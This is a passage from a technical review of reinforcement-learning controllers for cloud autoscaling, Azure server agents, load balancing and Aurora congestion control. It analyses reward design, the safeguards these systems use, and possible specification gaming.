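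This makes specification gaming an unlikely explanation. A system that games its reward gets a better score, but the learned controller scored worse than a simple rule even when reconfigurations carried almost no penalty. It may not have finished learning. *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (Rossi, 2021) attributes another controller's constant scaling in a later simulation to its continued exploration of different actions. Because the penalty was so low, training did little to reduce the 2019 controller's changes. An operator could have seen the difference by counting reconfigurations, but not from the total cost alone.

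### How a ten-second delay produced a 965-unit lead

The learned controller's one large win came more from the threshold rule's poor response to late measurements than from learning. For example, a service might have four containers but need five, with a threshold rule that can add or remove one per second. The rule adds the fifth container, which is enough, but its late measurements still show an overload for the next ten seconds, so it keeps adding containers until it reaches its maximum of ten. The measurements then show idle containers, and the rule removes them until too few are left. In the re-test, the threshold rule swung between its limits in much the same way, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the running containers could handle.

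The HPA-style controller avoided these swings. It ignored deviations of up to 10% from its target, and it removed containers only after demand had stayed low for five minutes, though it could add them immediately. The learned controller still had a lower cost in all 30 windows with delayed measurements, but its lead was only 23 units. Khilji and colleagues then tried eight combinations of target and waiting period. The lead never exceeded 62 units, and the HPA-style controller had the lower cost whenever its target was 60% or higher.

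Under normal conditions, the HPA-style controller had a cost about 54 units higher than the threshold rule's, probably in part because the controller kept spare containers running while it waited.

Other researchers are more critical of the HPA. Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Mitigating Temporal Blindness in Kubernetes Autoscaling*, argue that it reacts too late to spikes and adds and removes resources erratically as traffic declines, and they propose reinforcement learning as a remedy. The re-test gives little support to the claim of erratic scaling, at least when the five-minute wait is switched on. The claim about spikes has better support from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who simulated six traffic patterns in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*. On bursty traffic, PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had 54% fewer violations than a well-tuned HPA but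 cost 24% more. The HPA was the cheapest acceptable controller on all six patterns and had no violations on three of them.

### Should a service promise be a limit or a reward term?

Khilji and colleagues also argue that it is a "category error" to make a service-level objective (SLO) one term in the cost function's sum and trade it against the others, because an SLO is a condition the system must maintain.

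Rossi's 2021 simulation illustrates the risk. Its cost function had only two terms, response time and resources, with weights that added up to 1. The table gives the share of time that responses exceeded the 15-millisecond target under two learning methods.

| Weight on response time | Q-learning | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 39% |
| 0 | 42% | 89% |

The last row is unsurprising, since training doesn't reward a learner for protecting something that doesn't count. The middle row is more troubling because, with the same weights, one method broke the promise three times as often as the other. The weight sets how heavily each violation is penalized, but an operator can't tell from it how many violations to expect.

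There is still a good case for weighted sums. Most SLOs allow some failures. Even Ant Group, a payment company with a stricter target than most, requires only that more than 99.9995% of requests succeed. A limit can also be impossible to meet. If traffic triples before a new container can start, every available action may violate the limit, which alone provides no way to choose the least bad one. BCOOLER, the cooling controller at the Trane sites, had a similar problem when conflicting limits left it with no permitted settings. Rossi adds that weights let users state what they want without having to work out which thresholds would achieve it.

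The two approaches are also closely related mathematically. Let $J_V(\pi)$ be the expected number of violations under policy $\pi$ and $J_K(\pi)$ the expected cost of everything else. An operator can pose either of these problems:

$$\min_\pi J_K(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; J_V(\pi) \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\pi \left[J_K(\pi) + \lambda J_V(\pi)\right].$$

Under mild conditions, for any limit $d$ on violations that the system can meet, there is a weight $\lambda$ at which the best policy under the limit is also a best policy for the weighted cost. This weight depends on the workload, so if the operator fixes $\lambda$ instead of $d$, the number of violations changes with the workload. The limit is usually easier to set correctly than the weight, as with temperature limits in a cooling plant.

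The term "category error" is therefore too strong for an SLO that allows a quota of failures. It fits better when a condition must hold at every moment, because a finite penalty can't guarantee that it will.

Neither approach removes the need to count violations separately. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the reward penalized a violation as heavily as running 100 containers for one step, although the service could use at most ten. One of the six learning algorithms, DDPG, still ran a single container regardless of traffic. This was a training failure rather than gaming, because the policy scored badly on its own reward.

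### Learned autoscalers in production

Khilji and colleagues state that reinforcement learning for managing cloud services isn't used in production at scale. Qiu (2024), in *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*, draws the milder conclusion that machine learning still falls short in production clouds.

The clearest counterexample is a live deployment at Ant Group, which the re-test doesn't cite. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *DeepScaling* (2022) that their learned autoscaler scaled 135 of the company's services for more than six months and saved an average of over 30,000 processor cores a day. Neural networks forecast each service's traffic and processor use, and a reinforcement learning policy chooses the number of containers that will keep processor use near a target. A separate monitor tracks the SLO, and a controller outside the policy raises the target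 until the service is close to missing the SLO, leaving a buffer for errors. This keeps the SLO out of the learned policy's trade-offs, much as Khilji and colleagues recommend.

The 135 services were less than 5% of the more than 3,000 that Ant Group ran, so it is debatable whether this counts as "at scale". Google's Autopilot is a borderline case. For each job, it picks whichever of several simple scaling rules would have worked best in the past. The re-test paper classes it as a conventional method with some machine learning added, while the AWARE paper, described below, calls Autopilot's selection method the simplest version of reinforcement learning. Microsoft has also built learning agents for its Azure servers, but these manage individual machines. It is safer to claim that learned controllers are rare in production than that nobody uses them.

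### How AWARE takes over from an existing autoscaler

In *AWARE* (2023), Qiu, Mao and colleagues designed a framework to make learned autoscaling safe enough for production clouds. They had found that a learned autoscaler, in its first 100 training episodes on a small cloud cluster, caused 56 times as many SLO violations as the standard Kubernetes autoscalers.

AWARE therefore starts with the standard autoscalers in control. The HPA sets the number of containers, and its vertical counterpart, the VPA, sets their size. The learned policy trains on records of their decisions. When the average reward reaches a threshold, the policy takes over and continues to learn on the live service. It stops learning once its average reward is high and steady enough, and starts again if the reward drops or becomes erratic.

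When reward drops, the learned policy by default keeps running the service while it retrains. Operators of high-stakes services can instead have the standard autoscalers (the HPA and VPA) take over during retraining.

The first handover may also be a weaker test than it appears. The team set the threshold at 130, about the average reward that the standard autoscalers earned. With a higher threshold, the standard autoscalers stayed in control indefinitely because the measured reward never reached it. This suggests that AWARE was measuring the standard autoscalers' reward, in which case reaching 130 is weak evidence that the learned policy is ready.

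In a live trial on 11 servers running artificial applications, this gradual start reduced violations during training by a factor of 16.9 compared with letting the policy learn on the service from the beginning. The trial used recorded patterns of real traffic but had no real customers.

AWARE's reward is itself a weighted sum:

$$r = \alpha\, n\, S + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i.$$

$U_i$ is the fraction of resource $i$ in use, and $n$ is the number of resources, here processors and memory. For a response-time promise, $S$ is 1 if the service keeps it, and otherwise the promised time divided by the actual time. In this invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.5:

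| | Keeps its promise | Takes twice as long as promised |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Processor and memory use | 40% each | 95% each |
| Reward | 1.40 | 1.45 |

A policy that learned to run the service slowly on crowded machines would earn the higher reward, which would be specification gaming if the operator cared most about meeting the SLO. Qiu and colleagues don't report this happening, but AWARE triggers retraining based on the average reward and how much it varies, so a steady 1.45 would not trigger it. The reward also has no term for reconfigurations, so a policy could make constant changes without a direct penalty. AWARE's users already enter their SLO in a settings file, so the monitor could check for violations and return control to the HPA and VPA when there are too many.

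## Learning agents on Azure servers

AWARE relies on the reward alone to decide when to retrain. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) proposed a framework for Microsoft's Azure cloud that also checks results without relying on the learned model. They used it to build three agents, small programs that each manage one resource on a server: processor speed, idle processor cores or memory.

These agents ran only on a single test server, where the researchers deliberately caused failures. Azure had 77 kinds of management agents in production, but in 2022 none of them learned on the servers where they ran. Wang and colleagues estimated that 35% of the 77 kinds could benefit from doing so.

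### Why it is hard to learn on a customer's server

Azure's customers rent virtual machines, each a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. An agent can't see inside a virtual machine, so it uses hardware counters to judge how well the customer's programs are running. Sending the data elsewhere for analysis is often impractical. One of the three agents predicts demand only 25 milliseconds ahead, and another can produce 100 MB of readings a minute from a modest virtual machine.

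At the scale of millions of servers, some readings will be wrong, for example because of a misconfigured driver, and a model will usually go on learning from them. A model can also be wrong when its data are right, because some programs change their behavior at random. Agents have lower priority than customers' programs, so a busy server can delay a prediction until it is out of date. And any agent that controls a shared resource can slow down customers or waste power. SOL has a safeguard for each of these problems:

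| Problem | Safeguard | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input data | Data validation, such as checking that a reading is within its possible range | Discard the reading |
| Wrong model | Regular assessment of the model's accuracy | Use default predictions while the model keeps learning |
| Late predictions | An expiry time for each prediction and a limit on how long to wait | Take a safe default action |
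| Harm to customers or the server | A check on end performance that doesn't use the model | Stop the agent's actions and undo the damage |

### Separating learning from acting

SOL runs each agent as two separate loops. The learning loop collects data, updates the model and puts predictions in a queue. The acting loop takes predictions from the queue and changes the server's settings. If no valid prediction arrives in time, the acting loop takes a conservative action.

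Separating learning from acting matters because learning needs far more computing power, so a busy server delays it more. If both ran in a single loop, a stalled model would leave the last setting in place, however outdated it was.

The end-performance check is part of the acting loop. When it detects a problem, it halts the agent's actions until the problem passes. Each agent also has a clean-up function that shuts it down and restores the server's normal settings. Azure's engineers can use this function at any time, even if the agent has crashed, without knowing how the agent works.

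Developers write the checks for their own agents. SOL makes sure the checks run, but it can't verify that they measure the right thing.

### How SmartOverclock chooses a processor speed

SmartOverclock sets the speed of the processor cores that a virtual machine uses. Faster cores help programs that do a lot of computing, but use much more power and do little for programs waiting for a disk.

The agent uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It goes through the same steps every second:

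1. It reads the processor's counters every 100 milliseconds and calculates the average number of instructions per second (IPS) across the virtual machine's cores.
2. It uses the IPS and the current speed to calculate the state and the reward.
3. It updates its estimate for the speed it has just used.
4. It chooses 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz for the next second. It follows its learned policy 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%.

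The standard Q-learning update in step 3 is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Wang and colleagues don't give the reward formula, but its purpose is to balance performance, as measured by IPS, against the cost of extra power.

The normal speed in the tests was 1.5 GHz. Overclocking means running a processor beyond its design limits, but the test processor could run at up to 2.6 GHz, so the experiments only imitated overclocking.

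One test program received a batch of computing work every 100 seconds and was idle in between. Running it constantly at 2.3 GHz improved performance by only 13% over SmartOverclock but used twice as much power. When the disk limited a program's performance, SmartOverclock kept the clock speed low except during its random experiments.

### Programs that look busy

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that IPS is an imperfect proxy, though they say it works well for most optimized programs. It would fail for a program that uses busy polling, which means repeatedly checking whether a message has arrived. At a higher speed, the program checks more often and so executes more instructions, but the message arrives no sooner.

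Suppose the reward is IPS minus 0.3 times power, with both set to 1 at normal speed, and that running at 2.3 GHz doubles the power. These invented figures compare three programs:

| Program | IPS at 2.3 GHz | Useful work at 2.3 GHz | Reward at 1.5 GHz | Reward at 2.3 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy computing | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Waiting for a disk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Busy polling | 1.53 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

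The agent would learn to run the polling program at high speed, doubling its power use for nothing. This would be specification gaming, and all four safeguards could miss it. The readings would be valid and the predictions on time. The model assessment compares the reward from overclocking with the reward expected at normal speed, so it would find an improvement. The end-performance check uses

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{unhalted cycles} - \text{stalled cycles}}{\text{total cycles}},$$

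which is roughly the share of processor cycles spent executing instructions. If $\alpha$ stays low, the check turns overclocking off. A polling loop would usually keep $\alpha$ high. Wang and colleagues report no such case, and none of their three test programs was designed to produce one.

Even a real gain in speed may not benefit the customer. In *SmartOClock*, Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) found that some services met their response-time targets on busy processors, while others missed them on fairly idle ones. In a test of a video-conferencing application on two virtual machines, one machine was heavily loaded, but the average load was already within the operator's target, so overclocking the busy machine would have sped it up unnecessarily.

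SmartOClock, a later Microsoft system tested on 36 servers, lets applications request overclocking based on their own measurements, such as response time. It also limits how long each processor can be overclocked. In a model of processor wear, a chip overclocked half the time aged five years in less than one year. SmartOverclock's safeguards don't track wear, so they wouldn't detect this aging.

Microsoft was still exploring reinforcement learning for overclocking in April 2024. *Intelligent Overclocking for Improved Cloud Efficiency* (Soni, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested simpler policies in simulations that used records from Microsoft's data centers, and left reinforcement learning for future work.

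### What happened when SmartOverclock's parts failed

Wang and colleagues broke one part of SmartOverclock at a time and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Injected failure | Test program | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of IPS readings are impossible values | Periodic batches | 17% lower performance | No loss of performance |
| The model always chooses the highest speed | Disk-limited | 268% more power | 18% more power |
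| Predictions stop for 30 seconds as a batch ends | Periodic batches | 36% more power | 3% more power |

In the last test, a version with a single loop kept the processor at high speed for 30 seconds after the work finished, while SOL's acting loop waited only five seconds before returning it to normal speed. In another test, the end-performance check turned overclocking off during a long idle period and allowed it again when work resumed.

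The researchers deliberately broke the data, the model and the timing but left the reward intact, which helps explain why the model assessment worked so well. When the broken model ran the disk-limited program at high speed, IPS hardly rose, so the reward was low and the mistake was detectable. The same model would have earned a high reward with a polling program.

### Borrowing cores and moving memory

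SmartHarvest lends customers' idle processor cores to a low-priority virtual machine and returns them when the customers need them. Wang, Arya and colleagues built the original version (*SmartHarvest*, 2021), which predicts how many cores the customers will need next. It learns continuously, though not by reinforcement learning, and penalizes predictions that are too low more than those that are too high. In their tests, it never raised tail latency, the response time of the slowest 1% of requests, by more than 10%.

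SmartHarvest's own actions can distort its data. If a customer needs six cores but the agent has left only four, the counters show four in use. A model trained on this reading will predict that four are enough, and the agent will keep lending out the other two. SmartHarvest therefore discards readings from periods when customers used every core available to them. In the SOL tests, tail latency rose by up to 40% without this safeguard and by much less than 10% with it.

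SOL's model assessment reduced the harm from a broken model by up to a factor of four. Delaying predictions by one second raised tail latency by up to 30% in a single-loop version, and using separate loops reduced that effect by up to a factor of three. The end-performance check measures how long customers' virtual cores wait for physical ones. If the wait is too long, the agent returns all the borrowed cores. This check is better than SmartOverclock's because it directly measures the harm SmartHarvest would cause a customer.

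SmartMemory moves rarely used data from fast memory to slower, cheaper memory. It scans memory to find these data, but frequent scans slow programs down. It sets the time between scans of each 2 MB region, from 0.3 to 9.6 seconds, using a bandit algorithm, a kind of reinforcement learning that chooses among options without tracking a changing state.

A region that SmartMemory seldom scans can look idle because the agent misses most of its use. To detect this, the agent scans a random 10% of regions at the highest rate. If its chosen rates would have missed more than 25% of the activity in those regions, it stops relying on the model and treats only the least-used 5% of regions as candidates for slow memory. The end-performance check uses hardware counters to measure the share of memory accesses that go to slow memory. If that share exceeds 20%, the agent starts moving the most heavily used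 regions back to fast memory.

The researchers tested SmartMemory on a program that alternated between 150 seconds of work and 80 seconds of sleep, which made its memory use hard to learn. The agent kept slow-memory use within the 20% limit 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them. The end-performance check corrected sudden problems immediately but took several minutes to correct one caused by a model that stayed wrong. When the model assessment was also on, the agent stopped using the bad predictions and avoided that problem.

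### SelfTune in production

*SelfTune* (Karthikeyan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning system deployed on the servers behind Microsoft services such as Exchange Online, its business email service. The servers must answer users' requests within milliseconds while also running background tasks such as indexing. A scheduler called Workload Manager limits how many background tasks can run at once. At each refresh, it raises the limit by one if the processor, disk, memory and network all have spare capacity, and halves it if any of them is overloaded. The learning system changes only the time between refreshes.

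Each server has its own copy of SelfTune, which receives a reward once a day. In some clusters, the reward is the grant ratio, the share of submitted background tasks that the scheduler ran. In others, it is the share of time that a resource was neither overloaded nor underused. SelfTune tries a setting slightly away from its current one, $w_t$, and then updates it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{\delta}\, r_t\, u_t.$$

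Here $u_t$ is the random direction of the experiment, $\delta$ is its size, $r_t$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate. When there is only one setting to tune, $u_t$ is either +1 or −1. Suppose a slightly longer interval gives a reward of 0.62 and a slightly shorter one gives 0.58. SelfTune moves toward whichever interval it has just tried, but it moves farther after trying the longer one, so the interval tends to grow over many days.

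Karthikeyan and colleagues compared servers using SelfTune with similar servers in the same cluster that kept the old setting:

| Cluster | Reward | Old interval | New median interval | Change in median grant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant ratio | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | +178% |
| 2 | Grant ratio | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | +37% |
| 3 | Healthy processor use | 6 seconds | 2.6 seconds | +18% |

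In Cluster 2, the scheduler went from checking for overload every six seconds to checking about every ten minutes. A scheduler that reacts late could improve its grant ratio by running more background tasks and leaving less room for users' requests, but it would then be failing at its main job. The published data don't show this happening, since the share of time in the healthy range didn't change significantly.

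Microsoft's *Automatic post-deployment management of cloud applications* reports that in an early rollout to more than 3,000 servers, throughput rose by at least 20% on heavily loaded servers, with "insignificant-to-mild degradation of disk health". Neither account gives the response times of users' requests, which would show most directly whether the extra background work slowed them.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tracked the number of background tasks completed each day, which was not part of the reward. They turned SelfTune on for a random half of a 750-server cluster, and the number rose by as much as 17%. When they turned SelfTune off, the number fell back to the level of the other half. The higher grant ratios therefore probably reflected real work.

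A sample program in the same paper has a reward that doesn't match its goal. Its scheduler is supposed to keep a server's load close to 80%, but the reward is the current load minus 0.80, so a load of 95% gets a reward of 0.15 and a load of 80% gets zero. A reward of $-|\text{load} - 0.80|$ would match the goal. The sample scheduler admits no new work when the load is above 80%, which would limit the harm. The deployed system used different rewards.

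SelfTune's main guardrail is its narrow role, because the scheduler's own rules still cut back background tasks when a resource is overloaded. Developers can also set a permitted range for each parameter. Microsoft introduced SelfTune on a few hundred servers at a time and expanded gradually, which allowed the comparisons with servers that weren't yet using it. Karthikeyan and colleagues don't describe an automatic check that would turn SelfTune off if users' requests slowed down.

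Microsoft later extended SelfTune to nearly 200,000 servers, a strong counterexample to Khilji and colleagues' claim that such systems aren't used in production at scale. However, SelfTune adjusts one setting a day and doesn't make every scheduling decision.

Its successor, *OPPerTune*, by Somashekar, Tandon and colleagues, accounts for the cost of making changes, to which Rossi's autoscaler gave little weight. Some settings can change without interrupting a service, while others require a restart. Changing one database setting caused almost eight seconds of downtime. OPPerTune lets operators specify the cost of changing each setting and uses it to decide how often to change that setting. It reduced disruptions by nearly 30% in tests. In two weeks of live use on two machine learning clusters, it also cut the time to complete jobs by 10% to 50%.

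### ProtoRAIL and overselling processor capacity

Most customers rent more processor capacity than they use. *ProtoRAIL* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server with 60 physical cores and three virtual machines that have each requested 16 virtual cores. At 1.2 physical cores per virtual core, these requests nearly fill the server. But the three machines rarely use more than 6, 12 and 8 virtual cores, or about 32 physical cores in total, which leaves about 28 idle.

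A cloud company can use the idle cores by oversubscribing the server, which means reserving less capacity for each virtual machine than its owner requested. But if too many customers become busy at once, their programs slow down. Microsoft's existing method used a simple rule to decide whether to oversubscribe a customer's machines, then applied the same percentage to all of them for as long as they ran.

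ProtoRAIL chooses the ratio of reserved to requested capacity using imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy examples of good decisions, so it has no reward to maximize. *Risk-aware Adaptive Virtual CPU Oversubscription in Microsoft Cloud* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains the method for an earlier version of the system. The examples come from records of how much processor capacity customers used. The system groups similar patterns of use, picks a real example to represent each group, and bases its decision for a new machine on the examples that most resemble it.

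The team chose imitation partly because it is hard to write a suitable reward for oversubscription, where the harm can be rare and delayed. Without a reward, the policy can't raise a score by overselling more aggressively, but it can still copy bad examples from the usage records, which are noisy and incomplete. As a guardrail, the system sends experts questions about doubtful examples and about decisions that reserve less than the customer used. The experts can approve or reject an example, merge two groups or split one, and their votes change how heavily the training penalizes errors. About six questions are enough. Language models can also judge whether patterns are similar, but the team found people better at subtle questions of risk.

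ProtoRAIL saved 20.5% of core hours, compared with 5.2% for the existing rule. It reserved too little capacity in about 0.2% of cases, down from 7%. The *ProtoRAIL* abstract reports savings of about 7% to 10% and at least a 90-fold reduction in risk, and mentions real deployments inside Microsoft. It is unclear how much of this evidence comes from live use, because the 2025 presentation labels its main results "Deployment Metrics" but describes the evaluation as a replay of two weeks of recorded processor use from 300 clusters.

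The difference matters because oversubscription can change the data that the policy learns from. A virtual machine can exceed its reserved share only when the server has spare capacity. On a full server, the records would show less demand than the customer had, as they did when SmartHarvest left a customer too few cores. A policy trained on those records could reserve even less the next time. Nobody has reported this problem with ProtoRAIL, but a replay of old records can't reveal it. As of May 2025, Microsoft had deployed ProtoRAIL for some of its internal customers and was running pilot studies for the rest.

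## Network traffic: request routing, sending rates and video quality

*Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* (Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues, 2017) measured how misleading old logs, like those used to evaluate ProtoRAIL, can be for request routing. A load balancer chooses which of several servers will answer each user's request. The researchers wanted to use old logs to find better routing policies without trying each policy on live traffic.

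### How to score a policy that has never run

Companies usually compare policies with A/B tests, which give each policy a share of the live traffic. A typical test at Microsoft's search engine Bing lasts two weeks, and even a large company can run only a few hundred at once. However, many load balancers already pick servers at random, so their logs are in effect the results of a large experiment.

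Each log entry $t$ contains the context $x_t$ (such as how busy each server was), the chosen server $a_t$, the response time $r_t$, and the probability $p_t$ with which the load balancer made that choice. The estimated response time of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_t)=a_t]\; r_t}{p_t}.$$

The term in bold is 1 if the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 if not. Dividing by $p_t$ makes up for the entries that drop out.

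In this invented log, a load balancer sent six requests to two servers at random:

| Server | Response times (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.58 |

A policy that always uses server 1 matches three of the six log entries, and their times add up to 0.93 seconds. The random policy that produced the log chose server 1 with probability 1/2, so each match counts double, and the estimated average is 2 × 0.93 / 6 = 0.31 seconds. The random policy averaged 0.44 seconds.

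Engineers can use one log to evaluate any number of policies, because each entry applies to every policy that would have made the same choice. The margin of error grows very slowly as they consider more policies, so they could search through a million. But the estimates are reliable only if one decision doesn't affect the conditions for the next.

### Why the policy with the best score was the slowest

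Lecuyer and colleagues built a prototype with two servers and Nginx, a widely used load balancer. Each server slowed down as its number of open connections grew, and server 2 was always slower than server 1 by a fixed amount. They scored four policies from a log of random routing, then ran each policy on the prototype:

| Policy | Estimate from the log | Measured when running |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 s | 0.44 s |
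| Server with the fewest connections | 0.36 s | 0.38 s |
| Learned policy | 0.32 s | 0.35 s |
| Always server 1 | 0.31 s | 0.70 s |

Server 1 looked fast in the log because random routing had given it only half the requests. When it received all of them, its response time more than doubled.

A simple model reproduces this jump. Suppose a server's response time is $L = a + bn$, where $n$ is the number of open connections. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average $n$ equals the rate at which requests arrive times $L$. If requests arrive at a total rate $\lambda$ and the server receives a share $s$ of them, then $n = \lambda s L$ and

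$$L = \frac{a}{1 - b\lambda s}.$$

With $a$ = 0.2 seconds and $b\lambda$ = 0.715, the server's response time is 0.31 seconds when it receives half the traffic and 0.70 seconds when it receives all of it. Slow responses keep connections open longer, which slows the server further.

Engineers often guard against bad policies by giving them a small share of the traffic first. In the same model, with $a$ = 0.365 seconds for server 2, this precaution would fail:

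| Share of requests using "always server 1" | Their response time | Response time of randomly routed requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 s | 0.43 s |
| 50% | 0.43 s | 0.44 s |
| 100% | 0.70 s | – |

Even at 50%, an A/B test would slightly favor the new policy, because the extra load on server 1 also slows the randomly routed requests sent there. Server 1's response time would be a better warning sign, since it would already have risen from 0.31 to 0.43 seconds.

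Choosing "always server 1" because of its score would be model exploitation, since response time was the right thing to measure but the estimate for this policy was wrong. No learner chose it in the experiment, though an automatic search that ranked the four policies by score would have. The learned policy was the fastest of the four in use. It predicted each server's response time from the current conditions and picked the faster server, so it could switch to server 2 when server 1 became busy.

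An estimator could account for the effects of earlier decisions by matching whole sequences of choices, but the log would contain few useful sequences. A load balancer that chooses randomly between two servers has about a one in a million chance of sending all of the next 20 requests to server 1. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest randomizing each server's share of the traffic over longer periods, so that the log also shows how the servers behave under heavy load.

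Scoring policies from logs worked much better for deciding how many minutes Microsoft's Azure cloud should wait before rebooting an unresponsive machine. Rebooting one machine has little effect on the others. With 3,500 log records, the median error was 8%, and Azure's engineers decided to deploy the learned policies.

In a third test, on the data store Redis, the reward didn't account for the space items took up. When memory was full, the policy had to choose an item to remove, and it earned more if nobody requested that item again for a long time. Users requested large items twice as often as small ones, but large items took up four times as much space, so four small items in the space of one large item would together get twice as many requests. The learned policy kept the large items anyway and found 48.7% of requested items in memory, about the same as random removal (48.5%). A hand-written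 rule that considered size reached 58.9%. The reward was a poor proxy, but the learned policy did no worse than random removal, so this is a weak case of gaming at most.

### Aurora's reward and the traffic it leaves out

Each sender on the internet has to decide how fast to transmit data without knowing who else is using the same link. If the senders transmit too fast, packets of data wait in a queue and some get lost. Most senders use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). CUBIC, the version of TCP that Linux uses by default, slows down whenever it loses a packet. When several senders follow rules like this, they tend to get similar shares of the link.

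Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a policy called Aurora to set the sending rate instead. Aurora observes recent delays and losses, then raises or lowers its rate. Its reward is

$$r = 10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

where throughput is in packets per second, latency is the delay in seconds, and loss is the fraction of packets that receive no acknowledgment.

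All three terms measure only Aurora's own traffic, so Aurora can raise its reward by taking capacity from other senders. Suppose Aurora and another sender share a link that carries 500 packets per second. With an equal split, Aurora earns 2,500 points for throughput. If it takes 450 packets per second, it earns 4,500. Even if this adds half a second of delay and 5% packet loss, Aurora still has 3,900 points, while the other sender gets only 50 packets per second.

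Aurora trained in a simulator with only one sender on one link. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* notes that these conditions mostly produced light congestion. Jay and colleagues then tested Aurora with real network software on emulated links, again with a single sender. It performed well at speeds from 1 to 128 megabits per second (Mbps), although it had trained only on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps. It also did better than CUBIC on links that lose packets at random, where slowing down doesn't help.

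Jay and colleagues warned that Aurora might treat TCP traffic unfairly. Worse, they said, if Aurora trained alongside TCP, it might learn to cause packet loss to make TCP slow down and free up capacity. The reward only weakly discourages this, because losing 1% of its packets loses Aurora 20 points, which it can recover by sending two more packets per second. This would be a clear case of specification gaming, but nobody has reported Aurora doing it.

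### What happens when Aurora shares a link

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project, retrained Aurora and had it share a simulated link with CUBIC. They also tried three changes to Aurora's training. These are averages over 50 runs:

| Version of Aurora | Aurora (Mbps) | CUBIC (Mbps) | CUBIC's loss compared with having the link to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.03 | 0.32 | 24% |
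| Penalty for exceeding a fair share | 3.24 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Extra inputs about competing traffic | 3.17 | 0.28 | 28% |
| Four times the penalty for packet loss | 2.35 | 0.45 | 12% |

The original Aurora sent 9.5 times as much data as CUBIC, but this ratio overstates the harm to CUBIC. CUBIC lost only about a quarter of the throughput it would have had alone, so Aurora probably got most of its advantage from capacity that CUBIC would have left unused. The larger loss penalty halved the harm because it made Aurora slow down more readily when the link was congested.

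The fairness penalty backfired. Mbrice and Liu had tuned it in tests against another copy of Aurora, not against CUBIC. They measured fairness in those tests with Jain's index,

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the throughput of sender $i$ and $N$ is the number of senders. For two senders, $J$ is 1 when they have equal shares and 0.5 when one has everything. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 2 improved the index from 0.81 to 0.88. At a weight of 5 it fell to 0.64, and the supposedly restrained sender took 3.1 Mbps while its competitor got 0.4.

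Mbrice and Liu suggest that the policy learned to speed up before the competitor arrived, when the penalty didn't apply, and then kept its position. That would be gaming, but they didn't test the explanation, and they trained only one policy at each weight. The penalty may also have been too small. If it used the same units as the reward, each extra packet per second above the fair share added 10 points and the penalty subtracted at most 5, so taking more than a fair share always increased the total. Two unmodified copies of Aurora had an index of 0.90, better than any modified version achieved against an unmodified one.

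*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that two Aurora senders never settled into stable rates in its simulated data center. The researchers call Aurora's reward naive and attribute the instability to each sender's limited view of the network and to both senders changing their behavior at the same time. Mbrice and Liu's simulator was much simpler, which may be why their two senders worked better together.

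Aurora trained without competitors, so it can't have learned to exploit them. Its behavior on shared links is mainly a failure on unfamiliar data. But adding competitors to the training without changing the reward could make the behavior worse, because Aurora could then learn to take their capacity.

### What formal verification found

Formal verification uses software to prove that a neural network behaves as required for every input in a given range, or to find an input for which it doesn't. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that a version of Aurora eventually speeds up if network conditions stay excellent. Earlier work had already shown that Aurora doesn't always slow down if conditions stay poor. Failing to slow down matters more to other users of the link than failing to speed up would, because they would suffer from the same congestion.

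Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) checked a retrained version of Aurora against three requirements in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. Aurora shouldn't switch from raising its sending rate to lowering it when more packets get through or when delays fall, and tiny changes in its measurements shouldn't reverse its decision in either direction. All three held across 70% of each input's range, but each failed somewhere in the full range.

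This version of Aurora has nine inputs, and the 70% figure applies to each one separately, so the proof covers only about 4% of the possible combinations (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Real measurements aren't spread evenly over those combinations, so 4% is not an estimate of how often Aurora is safe.

Zangooei and colleagues found a failure in a learned controller that allocates wireless capacity. When the network was nearly idle, changing its inputs by 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The controller had probably seen few such situations in training.

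These are failures on unusual inputs, not specification gaming. Verification could detect gaming only if it violated a written requirement. None of the requirements for Aurora mentions other senders, so a policy could meet all of them and still take most of a shared link.

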